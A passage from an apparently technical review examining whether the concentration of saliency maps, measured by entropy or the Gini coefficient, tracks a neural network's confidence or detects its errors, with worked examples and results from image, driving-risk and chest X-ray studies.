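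At each moment, He and colleagues computed each cue's share of the absolute SHAP values. They measured concentration mainly by the largest share, and also by attribution entropy and an effective number of cues. They expected that the network might depend on fewer cues when perceived risk was high.

The largest share rose modestly with risk. The median slope within events was 0.011 per point of perceived risk, so if the relationship were linear, the largest share would grow by about 0.11 over a scale of 0 to 10. The trend appeared both when He and colleagues divided risk levels into bins holding equal numbers of moments and when they used bins of equal width. In each case they resampled the data so that every bin drew on the same number of events. They also estimated the slopes without bins, and these were significantly above zero across the 105 events.

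The direction in which risk is changing seems to matter more than its level. Attribution was more concentrated while risk was rising than while it was stable or falling, and it moved to different cues. At medium risk, conflict cues, such as the braking needed to avoid a collision, held 43 per cent of the attribution when risk was stable and 58 per cent when it was rising. At high risk the figures were 40 and 59 per cent. The size of the largest share alone would miss this shift, because it does not show which cue holds that share.

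Some variables appear twice among the cues, as the current value and as a five-second average, and SHAP may divide the credit between the two versions. The largest share could then understate how much the network depends on, say, the distance to the next car. Summing the shares within families of cues, as He and colleagues did for conflict and stability, reduces this problem because a split within a family does not change the family's total.

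The attributions show which cues the network uses to predict the risk curve, but the people who watched the videos may have judged danger by other cues that correlate with these. The network also predicts perceived risk, not its own uncertainty about that risk. A concentrated map at a dangerous moment means that one cue accounts for much of the predicted risk, but the prediction may or may not be reliable.

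## The view that concentration says little about the decision

Entropy and the Gini coefficient use only each feature's share of the attribution. A model's confidence depends on how much evidence it has for its answer and how far that evidence conflicts. Sceptics point out that the shares determine neither quantity, so a concentrated map can accompany any level of confidence. Small models and some arithmetic are enough to check this.

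### Gradient maps of a linear model

Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, gives each input $x_i$ a fixed weight $w_i$. It adds the weighted inputs to a constant $b$, the bias, and turns the sum $z$, known as the logit, into a probability $p$:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ for every input, so the shares in the gradient map are always $|w_i|/\sum_j |w_j|$. Taking the derivative of the probability instead multiplies every score by $p(1-p)$, which cancels in the shares.

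With weights of 3 and 1 and no bias, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.562 nats. The model gives a probability of 0.002 for the input (−2, 0), 0.5 for (0, 0) and 0.998 for (2, 0), but the entropy is the same for all three. Every correct prediction would tie with every wrong one on entropy, so entropy would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 even if the model's confidence perfectly separated its errors from its correct predictions.

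This result carries over only partly to deep networks, whose gradients change with the input. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so a small change to a picture can change the class score without changing the gradient map. But different photographs will activate different units, so their maps can differ in concentration.

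Some attribution methods give scores that depend on the input even in a linear model. Gradient-times-input, for example, multiplies each derivative by its feature's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compare it with the plain gradient using two investments that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient map gives the second investment 90 per cent of the attribution, because an extra dollar earns more there. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient-times-input gives the first investment 91 per cent, because it produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. The two maps have almost the same entropy, 0.31 and 0.30 nats, although they give most of the attribution to different investments.

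### Doubling the input

In a logistic regression without a bias, the gradient-times-input scores $w_i x_i$ add up to the logit. Doubling every input doubles the logit and every score, but leaves the scores' relative sizes unchanged. If the logit goes from 1 to 2, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88, while the map's entropy, Gini coefficient and spatial variance stay the same.

The same holds for some deep networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study networks that have no bias in any layer and use only operations that scale with their input, such as ReLUs and average or maximum pooling. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies every class score by $\alpha$:

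$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$$

The gradient is the same at $\alpha x$ as at $x$, because the input and the output have changed by the same factor. The gradient-times-input scores are all multiplied by $\alpha$, so each score's share of the total stays the same. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient-times-input, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

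Suppose such a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, gives the first class a probability of 0.67. Halving every input value lowers the picture's contrast and halves the scores, so the probability drops to 0.51. The entropy of the map is the same for both pictures.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Removing the biases reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the network's five best guesses, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Lowering the contrast of the test pictures sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but did not change that of the bias-free version. In their example picture, reducing the contrast to 0.3 of the original changed only the scale of the bias-free network's map,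 but it changed the pattern of the ordinary network's map. The argument from scaling is therefore exact only without biases, because in an ordinary network a change of contrast can also change the map's concentration.

The contrast experiment also gives some support to concentration scores. The bias-free network makes the same errors at every contrast, so its lower confidence on a faint picture doesn't mean that it is more likely to be wrong. A concentration score therefore loses no information about errors by ignoring contrast here. The experiment shows that scaling a picture can change confidence without changing concentration, but it doesn't show which of the two better predicts errors.

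### Evidence that cancels

Taking absolute values removes the signs of the scores. The table gives four invented predictions by a model with four features and no bias. For each prediction, the signed scores add up to the logit.

| Signed scores | Logit | Probability | Normalized entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, −3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (+3, +3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
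| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

The scores (+3, −3, 0, 0) give a concentrated map for a prediction with a probability of 0.50, while (+1, +1, +1, +1) give a perfectly even map for a nearly certain one. Under the scatter view, we would expect the reverse. Changing −3 to +3 in the first example raises the probability to 0.998 without changing any share.

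A single formula covers all four cases. Let $T$ be the sum of the absolute scores, $p_i$ the shares, and $s_i$ the sign of each score, +1 or −1. Then

$$z = b + T\sum_i s_i p_i$$

The sum on the right measures the balance of the evidence. It is 1 when all the evidence favours the class, 0 when the evidence cancels out and −1 when all of it counts against the class. Scaling removes the total $T$, and taking absolute values removes the signs. Since the total and the signs can vary freely, the same shares can occur with a probability near 0, 0.5 or 1.

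Opoku and Banahene's conflict score equals one minus the absolute value of this balance, which may be why it did better than entropy on two of their three datasets.

Concentration measures ignore the total and the signs of the values by design. Hurley and Rickard assume that a sparsity measure uses only magnitudes, and their Scaling criterion requires it to ignore the total. Dalton originally proposed that multiplying all incomes by a constant should reduce inequality, but scale invariance later replaced this rule. Ignoring the total makes sense when comparing inequality between countries, but confidence depends on the total.

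Cancellation also occurs in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from pictures and film reviews, then compared the sum of the removed features' signed scores with the change in the network's output. For every task, the two were almost perfectly correlated for at least some set sizes, and the researchers conclude that inputs can contain evidence against a class. Removing pixels with negative scores from a digit classifier's input raised its output. However, gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong on the larger Inception V3 network, so keeping the signs would not always recover the true balance of evidence.

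### The class activation map as a rearranged class score

In one common type of image classifier, the total that scaling removes is the class score itself, apart from a bias. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids $A_k$, each with $H \times W$ cells. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and a linear layer combines the means into a score for class $c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)\right)$$

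Here $w_{kc}$ is the weight of grid $k$ for the class, and $(u,v)$ is a position in the grid. The two sums can swap places. Adding up the weighted grids first gives one value per cell,

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$$

which is the class activation map that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. Substituting it into the score gives

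$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the class score. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) include the bias and argue that the map rearranges evidence already in the score and is not an independent measurement of the decision.

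Dividing the map by its sum therefore removes the class score. On a 2 × 2 grid, the maps (12, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3) both sum to 12, so without a bias both give a score of 3. In a yes-or-no task, both get a probability of 0.95, although their normalized entropies are 0 and 1. The map (1, 0, 0, 0) is as concentrated as (12, 0, 0, 0), but its score is 0.25 and its probability is 0.56.

After the division, the map still shows which cells hold the evidence and how unevenly it is spread among them. The class score doesn't contain this information, because pooling averages over the cells. Concentration is therefore not just another form of confidence. But the network doesn't use concentration after the last convolutional layer. Replacing every grid with a flat grid of the same mean would remove all the map's concentration without changing any class score.

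Integrated Gradients has a similar property for individual pixels, because its scores sum to the change in the output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially desirable when the output is used as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums, and not only to pick the top label. Confidence is also such a number. It depends on the total of the scores, and converting the map to shares discards that total.

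The probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes, which its map does not show. A class with a score of 5 has a probability of 0.99 if the only other class scores 0, but 0.5 if the other class also scores 5. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. This is only one picture, but it shows that a map can mark the right object even when the network gives its class almost no probability.

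Grad-CAM doesn't follow the identity exactly. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient of the class score is $w_{kc}/(HW)$ in every cell of grid $k$. Grad-CAM therefore divides the class activation map by $HW$ and then sets its negative values to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked the match between the two methods on eight chest X-rays and found differences of at most 0.000015 after rescaling, against a peak value of 31.25. If the negative values of $M_c$ have a total size of $Q_c$, the Grad-CAM map sums to

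$$z_c - b_c + \frac{Q_c}{HW}$$

The Grad-CAM total equals the score minus its bias only if no cell counts against the class. For example, the map (12, −4, −4, −4) sums to 0, so without a bias the probability is 0.5. Its Grad-CAM map is (3, 0, 0, 0), the same as for (12, 0, 0, 0), where the probability is 0.95. So even an unscaled Grad-CAM map can be the same for a clear answer and a tie.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a test of how well the maps located objects in ImageNet pictures, the error rate was 59.65 per cent with this step and 74.98 per cent without it. They interpret the negative values as confusion between classes that occur together. If so, removing them helps to locate the object but discards a possible sign of uncertainty.

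The identity applies to networks such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, but not to VGG, which ends in several fully connected layers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) also examines networks that end in one linear layer without pooling, where each cell has its own weight. Grad-CAM averages these weights over the grid. HiResCAM, the method the paper introduces, multiplies each cell by its own weight, so its map still sums to the score minus the bias.

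Grad-CAM's averaging of the weights can scatter the map. Suppose a single grid has values (2, 1, 1, 1) and weights (4, 0, 0, 0), so that only the first cell affects the score. HiResCAM gives (8, 0, 0, 0), but Grad-CAM uses the average weight of 1 and gives (2, 1, 1, 1), with a normalized entropy of 0.96. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps for 250 combinations of picture and class. For 16 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger. When a network's weights vary between cells, a scattered Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect the averaging more than the decision.

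### The reply from statistical association

A defender of concentration scores can accept that these examples show no logical link between concentration and confidence or correctness, because a warning sign doesn't need one. In trained deep networks, wrong predictions might usually have more scattered maps than correct ones, even though exceptions are easy to construct. A real photograph may never produce the flat grids that leave the class scores unchanged.

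An association could arise as in the earlier example of a 7 × 7 map with a constant background, where entropy rose as the evidence for the object weakened. If that map is the class activation map of a pooling network without a bias, the class score is the average of the map's cells. The score then falls from 249/49, or 5.1, to 69/49, or 1.4, as the entropy rises. If every picture followed this pattern, low scores would always go with scattered maps.

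If entropy only tracked the network's confidence score, it would be redundant, because anyone who runs the network already has that score. To be useful alongside confidence, concentration has to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions that have similar confidence. This could happen if, for example, a network made confident mistakes by responding to a texture that covers the whole picture, while its confident correct answers depended on compact objects.

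Testing for such an association requires labelled inputs that the network didn't see in training. For each prediction, researchers would record the confidence, the concentration and whether it was correct. They would then fit one error detector to confidence alone and another to both measures, and compare their AUROCs on inputs not used for fitting. If adding concentration improved the AUROC by too much to be chance, the result would support the defenders, even if nobody could explain it. A good AUROC for concentration alone would not be enough, because it might come entirely from the overlap with confidence.

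Differences between classes can also create a misleading association between concentration and error. Suppose a network labels 100 pictures "bird" and is right about 95 of them, and labels another 100 "beach" and is right about 70. If all the bird maps have the same low entropy and all the beach maps the same high entropy, entropy can't identify the errors within either class. Yet its AUROC for detecting errors across all 200 predictions is 0.72, because it separates the easier class from the harder one. The predicted label alone would give the same AUROC, so both detectors should include the label.

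An association may also disappear when the data change or when researchers retrain the network from another random seed. Chapagai and colleagues tested the first possibility on chest X-rays, with hypotheses specified in advance. They fitted detectors with and without a saliency score on half of the test patients from the training hospital, then evaluated them on the other half and on X-rays from other hospitals, where the saliency score brought no useful gain. The score was the share of attribution on the chest divided by the chest's share of the image, so entropy and the Gini coefficient would need separate tests.

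## Whether different measures and attribution methods agree

To test whether the concentration of a saliency map can detect errors, a researcher has to choose an attribution method and a measure of concentration. If another reasonable choice would rank the predictions differently, the score depends more on the researcher's choice than on the network. In an appendix, Myana and colleagues compare the average scores of six attribution methods on six ImageNet networks.

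All six methods use gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the picture with random noise added. IDGI follows the same path as Integrated Gradients but divides each change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Blur IG starts from a blurred picture, and Guided IG bends the path to avoid steep gradients. ERIG is their own method, with the temperature set to 3. These are the results for ResNet101:

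| Method | Normalized entropy | Gini coefficient | Grey-level entropy (bits) | JPEG size ratio | LINV-C | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.998 | 0.699 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 6.6 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.997 | 0.600 | 6.7 | 0.49 | 10.1 | 0.129 |
| Blur IG | 0.998 | 0.730 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 6.6 | 0.064 |
| Guided IG | 0.998 | 0.804 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 0.045 |
| IDGI | 0.891 | 0.835 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 9.4 | 0.021 |
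| ERIG | 0.875 | 0.747 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 16.8 | 0.162 |

The JPEG ratio is the size of the compressed map relative to the uncompressed one, and LINV-C estimates noise, with higher values for cleaner maps. ERIG gave the most concentrated maps on all six networks when concentration was measured by entropy, but IDGI did on five of them when it was measured by the Gini coefficient. The rank correlation between the entropy and Gini orderings of the six methods is only 0.09 on ResNet101.

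The Gini coefficient also depends more on the attribution method than on the network. The gap between the highest and lowest coefficients is 0.20 to 0.31 across the six methods on a single network, but only 0.04 to 0.14 across the six networks with a single method. A coefficient of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

A constant difference between attribution methods would not affect AUROC for failure detection, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the predictions. The table gives averages over images, so it can't show whether entropy and Gini rank individual images the same way. Checking this would require the correlation between the two scores across images, for a single network and attribution method.

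### Spikes, quiet backgrounds and grey pictures

Myana and colleagues explain the different winners by the shape of the maps. IDGI puts much of its attribution on a few isolated pixels with extremely large values, which raises the Gini coefficient, but the rest of its map is still noisy. ERIG has no such pixels and a less noisy background, which lowers the entropy. The two measures disagreed for the same reason in the earlier four-feature example.

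However, they computed entropy from an 8-bit greyscale rendering of the map and the Gini coefficient from a separate visualization. For a given Gini coefficient, entropy is highest when the map's values grow exponentially with rank. At Integrated Gradients' coefficient of 0.699, normalized entropy on a 224 × 224 map can be at most 0.92, so no single non-negative map could have both that coefficient and an entropy of 0.998. The same limit applies to averages over many maps. IDGI's entropy of 0.891 is also above its limit of 0.86.

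A grey background would explain the entropies near 1. Software that renders a signed map in greyscale often makes negative scores dark, zero mid-grey and positive scores light. Suppose 1 per cent of the pixels have a score of +100, another 1 per cent have −100 and the rest have 0. If zero becomes grey level 128, the picture has a normalized entropy of 0.999, because nearly every pixel has the value 128. The absolute values of the same scores have a normalized entropy of 0.64.

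Myana and colleagues don't specify which grey level stands for zero, so this is an inference, but their results support it. The four methods that can easily give scores of both signs have entropies above 0.996 on every network, while the entropies for IDGI and ERIG, whose scores mostly share one sign, range from 0.82 to 0.94.

The second pattern is that, on four of the six networks, including ResNet101, entropy ranks Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Blur IG and Guided IG in exactly the reverse of their order by Gini. Rescaling could explain this. Stretching a map to the full range from black to white pushes most pixels towards grey if a few values are extreme. A more concentrated map would then have a higher entropy, when it should have a lower one.

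Part of the disagreement between entropy and Gini therefore probably comes from the rendering. A grey background should affect the comparison between IDGI and ERIG less, but rounding to 256 levels can still remove values below about 0.2 per cent of the peak. Computing entropy and Gini from the same shares would show how much disagreement remains.

### Why IDGI's maps match objects poorly

IDGI's maps are concentrated because it uses squared gradients. Squaring gradients of 3 and 1, for example, raises the larger one's share of the total from 0.75 to 0.90. Yet IDGI had the lowest overlap with the labelled object on all six networks. To measure overlap, Myana and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above each of 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95. At each threshold, they divided the area shared by the kept pixels and the object by the total area the two covered, then averaged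 the results. They attribute IDGI's low scores to irregular gradients at a few pixels, which squaring amplifies.

Concentration alone could produce this low overlap, even if the attribution fell in the right place. When one pixel has a much higher value than the others, few pixels pass even the lowest threshold. If the object covers 30 per cent of the picture and the pixels that pass cover 0.5 per cent, all of them on the object, the overlap is only 0.017, close to IDGI's 0.021 on ResNet101.

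Two other tests suggest that IDGI's top pixels matter to ResNet101. When Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in the order given by each map, IDGI's order produced the highest average confidence. When they removed features instead, IDGI's order produced the lowest. ERIG came close on both tests. So although IDGI's maps outline objects poorly, their few bright pixels aren't necessarily noise.

LINV-C measures noise more directly. It applies a 3 × 3 filter that returns zero where the map's values are flat or change steadily, then takes minus the base-10 logarithm of the remaining variance. Unlike entropy and Gini, this score changes if the pixels are scrambled. Across the 36 combinations of method and network, LINV-C had a rank correlation of 0.66 with low entropy and 0.36 with a high Gini coefficient. It had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with two measures of how little a map changes when the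 image changes slightly. Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration may be a by-product of removing noise but doesn't measure noise.

Some of that high correlation may come from the size of the scores. Dividing a map by 10 raises LINV-C by 2 and makes the map move a tenth as far. A third stability measure, which corrects for the size of the scores, had a correlation of 0.52 with LINV-C, or 0.17 when ERIG is excluded.

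### Standard and adversarially trained CLIP models

Agreement was closer in a comparison of several networks under one attribution method. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared the standard version of CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a common space, with four versions fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes. For each version, they trained a linear model to predict the network's representation of a picture from brain scans of a person looking at it. They then hid patches of the picture and recorded how much the match between the predicted and actual representations fell, so the resulting maps explain that match rather than a classification.

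FARE and TeCoA in the table are two adversarial fine-tuning methods, and the number is the attack strength. The figures are averages for the first person's scans, with the range over 982 test pictures in brackets.

| Model | Gini coefficient | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.233 (0.078–0.420) | 0.991 (0.973–0.999) |
| FARE-2 | 0.252 (0.056–0.559) | 0.989 (0.949–0.999) |
| FARE-4 | 0.265 (0.050–0.612) | 0.987 (0.939–0.999) |
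| TeCoA-2 | 0.236 (0.052–0.589) | 0.989 (0.944–0.999) |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.247 (0.050–0.628) | 0.988 (0.934–0.999) |

The adversarially trained models had slightly more concentrated maps on average, consistent with the results of Chalasani and colleagues. Entropy and Gini agreed on the direction of the difference from standard CLIP in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four people and four adversarially trained models. In the other comparison, the Gini coefficients differed by only 0.003. The differences between models were small compared with those between pictures. Each adversarially trained model also gave some maps that were more concentrated than any of standard CLIP's for the same person.

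The attribution method partly explains why all the entropies are so high. It hid overlapping patches up to 65 pixels wide. If the match depended on a single pixel of a 224 × 224 picture, hiding any patch that covered that pixel would lower the match. With patches centred on every third pixel, as in this study, the map's normalized entropy would still be about 0.7.

Bok and colleagues also pooled the maps, replacing each block of values with its largest value. As the blocks grew, the entropy of standard CLIP's maps stayed fairly stable, while the entropy of the adversarially trained models' maps fell. The same happened when they averaged each block instead. The Gini coefficient also changed more for the adversarially trained models.

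Some of the fall in normalized entropy occurs because pooling lowers the maximum entropy. As with enlargement, the Theil index doesn't change if the map is constant within each block. Going from 75 × 75 values to 15 × 15 would then lower an entropy of 0.991 to 0.986 and one of 0.987 to 0.979, which widens the gap without any change in the pattern. This can't explain the Gini result, because the Gini coefficient of such a map would stay the same. A plausible explanation is that the adversarially trained models' maps differ more between large regions, while standard CLIP's maps vary more between neighbouring pixels. If so, the models would look more different at a coarse resolution than at a fine one.

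Maps with similar concentration could also highlight very different locations. For the first person, the brightest 1 per cent of pixels in standard CLIP's map overlapped with those in an adversarially trained model's map by an average of only 0.04 to 0.08.

### Maps that change with the training seed

Retraining the same network on the same data can also change the attribution, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on ImageNette that differed only in these random choices. Their accuracies were all between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, but the gradient maps of two networks sometimes highlighted almost entirely different areas of the same picture.

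To measure this variation, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score over the 30 networks and took a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

If the ratio is $r$, the maps of two independently trained networks have a cosine similarity of roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$. A similarity of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no relation. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on ImageNette, with the similarity calculated from the average ratio.

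| Attribution method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate similarity of two maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1 in the tests on photographs. This comparison favours Grad-CAM somewhat, because its values are never negative and so can't cancel when averaged. Even independent random values from an exponential distribution, which share no common pattern, have a ratio of 1. Gradient maps were noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones. A picture's ratio did not correlate with the quality of the prediction, so unstable maps were not a sign of uncertain predictions in these tests.

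Woerl and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated the saliency maps were. Entropy could be stable across seeds even though the maps aren't, or it could vary so much that retraining changes how the predictions rank by entropy. A study can check this by training several networks with different seeds and correlating their entropies across the same images, without averaging the maps first.

Their remedy was to average the maps of many networks, and averaging 30 raises the ratio about 5.5-fold. SmoothGrad needs only one network. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, trained networks on separate parts of ImageNet and found that SmoothGrad maps agreed better across these networks than plain gradient maps did. They also proved an upper bound on how much replacing one training example can change the smoothed map. This bound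 shrinks as the added noise grows, but their bound on the smoothed map's distance from the plain gradient map grows in proportion to the noise. Smoothing can therefore make maps more repeatable but less faithful to the network's own gradient.

### Maps from networks with random weights

A saliency map should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones and, separately, by training networks on random labels. According to Woerl and colleagues' summary, many popular methods gave maps that could be independent of the higher layers' weights and didn't change when the labels were random. Such maps mostly reflect the image and the network's architecture. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best in these tests.

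Later results suggest that passing this randomization test is a minimum requirement. Plain gradients did well on it, but their signal-to-noise ratio across seeds was below 1 for every network that Woerl and colleagues tested on photographs. Ye and Farnia also note that stability across training runs doesn't imply that a method will pass or fail the randomization tests. A method that ignored the weights would be perfectly stable across seeds but fail the randomization tests, so a study needs both checks.

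The same test can be applied to the concentration score itself, which can fail even when the map passes. For example, Integrated Gradients gives the black background of a handwritten digit no attribution, whatever the weights. If the digit covers a fifth of the picture, the Gini coefficient is therefore at least 0.8 for both trained and random networks. If randomizing the weights barely changes how pictures rank by entropy, the score reflects little of what the network has learned.

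### Choices to fix and report

Including gradient signs can improve a saliency map on one test and worsen it on another. Myana and colleagues also tried a version of ERIG that multiplies each weight by the sign of its gradient. On ResNet101, this raised the overlap with the object from 0.162 to 0.251, but the score for revealing the top-ranked pixels first fell from 0.489 to 0.311.

There is no agreed baseline either. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* describes the choice as ambiguous and proposes a uniform baseline meant to carry no information. When Myana and colleagues replaced ERIG's black baseline with Gaussian noise, the overlap fell from 0.132 to 0.032 on the EVA-02 network but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101. The results of checking a baseline on one network may therefore not hold for another. Another setting is the number of steps along the path, which Singhi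 and Kumari (2024) varied in *Strengthening Interpretability*, their reproduction of the work on IDGI.

To make a concentration score reproducible, a study needs to report at least the following:

| Choice | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Attribution method | The output explained, the layer, the number of steps or samples, any temperature or noise level, and the number of training seeds |
| Signs | How the colour channels were merged, and whether negative scores were dropped, made positive or shifted |
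| Resolution | The size of the original map, and any pooling or enlargement before scoring |
| Baseline | The values that stand for a missing feature, and the results with at least one alternative |
| Threshold | Any cut-off or clipping of pixel values, and the score above which a prediction is flagged |
| Normalization | Whether the shares come from raw scores or a rendered picture, any constant added, the formula for the measure, and the treatment of all-zero maps |

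Researchers should make these choices before looking at the errors. Two options for each of the six choices give 64 possible scores. Suppose a test set has 40 wrong predictions and 1,000 correct ones, and none of the scores is related to whether a prediction is wrong. If the 64 scores were independent, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.61 on average. Real scores are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but an AUROC of that size is weak evidence if the study reports only its best combination. It also helps to repeat the main analysis under alternative settings, as He and colleagues did when they divided perceived risk into bins in two ways.

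## Whether concentration detects errors that confidence misses

A concentration score is worth computing as an error detector only if it catches errors that low confidence misses, and its AUROC alone can't show whether it does.

Suppose confidence has an AUROC of 0.70 and concentration an AUROC of 0.65, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread for correct and wrong predictions. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each group, their best combination has an AUROC of 0.74. If their correlation within each group is 0.73, the best combination stays at 0.70, so concentration adds nothing. Concentration could also help if its own AUROC were only 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 with confidence within each group, it would raise the combined AUROC to 0.73, because it helps remove variation in confidence that is unrelated to errors. A correlation between concentration and error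 is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for concentration to improve on confidence, so studies have to measure the gain directly.

The usual baseline is the top class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to separate correct from wrong test predictions and measured the separation with AUROC.

### Other signals that had to beat confidence

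Other second signals have had difficulty matching the top class probability at detecting errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation, blur or JPEG compression. On unaltered data, the consistency score detected errors less well than the top class probability in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen pretrained layers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation.

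Their explanation starts from the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the two highest class scores. If a change to the picture moves the vector of class scores by $\Delta$, it can change the predicted label only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

The margin is already part of the network's output, so consistency can add information only if the class scores move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. On unaltered data they hardly did, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515 at a fixed margin. Consistency was more useful where something had corrupted the confidence itself. It separated adversarial pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the top class probability. It also beat the margin on noisy photographs, but not under other kinds of shift.

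Adding a weak signal to a good error detector can make it worse. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier's confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.923. A score based on distance in the network's feature space reached only 0.822 alone, and adding it to a combination of two confidence scores lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. *ShiftGuard* does not use saliency maps, but a concentration score also has to improve error detection when combined with confidence.

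### Chest X-rays from three datasets

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps after a real change of hospital. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested both on other NIH patients and on two outside datasets.

| Dataset | Hospitals | X-rays | Source of the labels | Decisions per model |
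|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, USA | 21,834 | Text mining of radiology reports | 262,008 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, USA | 720 | Consensus of three or five radiologists | 5,760 |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 3,000 | Consensus of five radiologists | 36,000 |

Each decision concerns one X-ray and one of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each model makes 303,768 decisions. The network flags a finding as present if its score exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH data. The margin, which is the distance between the score and that threshold, measures confidence.

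Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. The thresholds also transferred poorly between hospitals. DenseNet-121 detected 42 per cent of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1 per cent at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford's patients for oedema with an AUROC above 0.82. Each network therefore made a different mix of errors at each hospital, so warnings about individual cases would have been useful.

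Chapagai and colleagues fixed three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected maps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and maps for correct flags to be more concentrated on the chest than maps for wrong flags. They also expected that adding this concentration to confidence would improve failure detection at the new hospitals.

### Anatomical enrichment

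Their score, anatomical enrichment, compares the attribution inside the chest with the area of the chest. If $R$ is the set of pixels in the chest region, $|R|$ their number, $N$ the number of pixels in the picture and $p_i$ the share of attribution at pixel $i$, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} p_i}{|R|/N}$$

Enrichment is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the picture's area. The score divides by area because hospitals frame the chest differently. A map that spreads attribution evenly has an enrichment of 1. If the chest fills 55 per cent of the picture and holds 88 per cent of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6, about the median for DenseNet-121's flags. Software outlines the lungs and heart and draws a slightly enlarged region around them, so scoring new X-rays doesn't require a radiologist.

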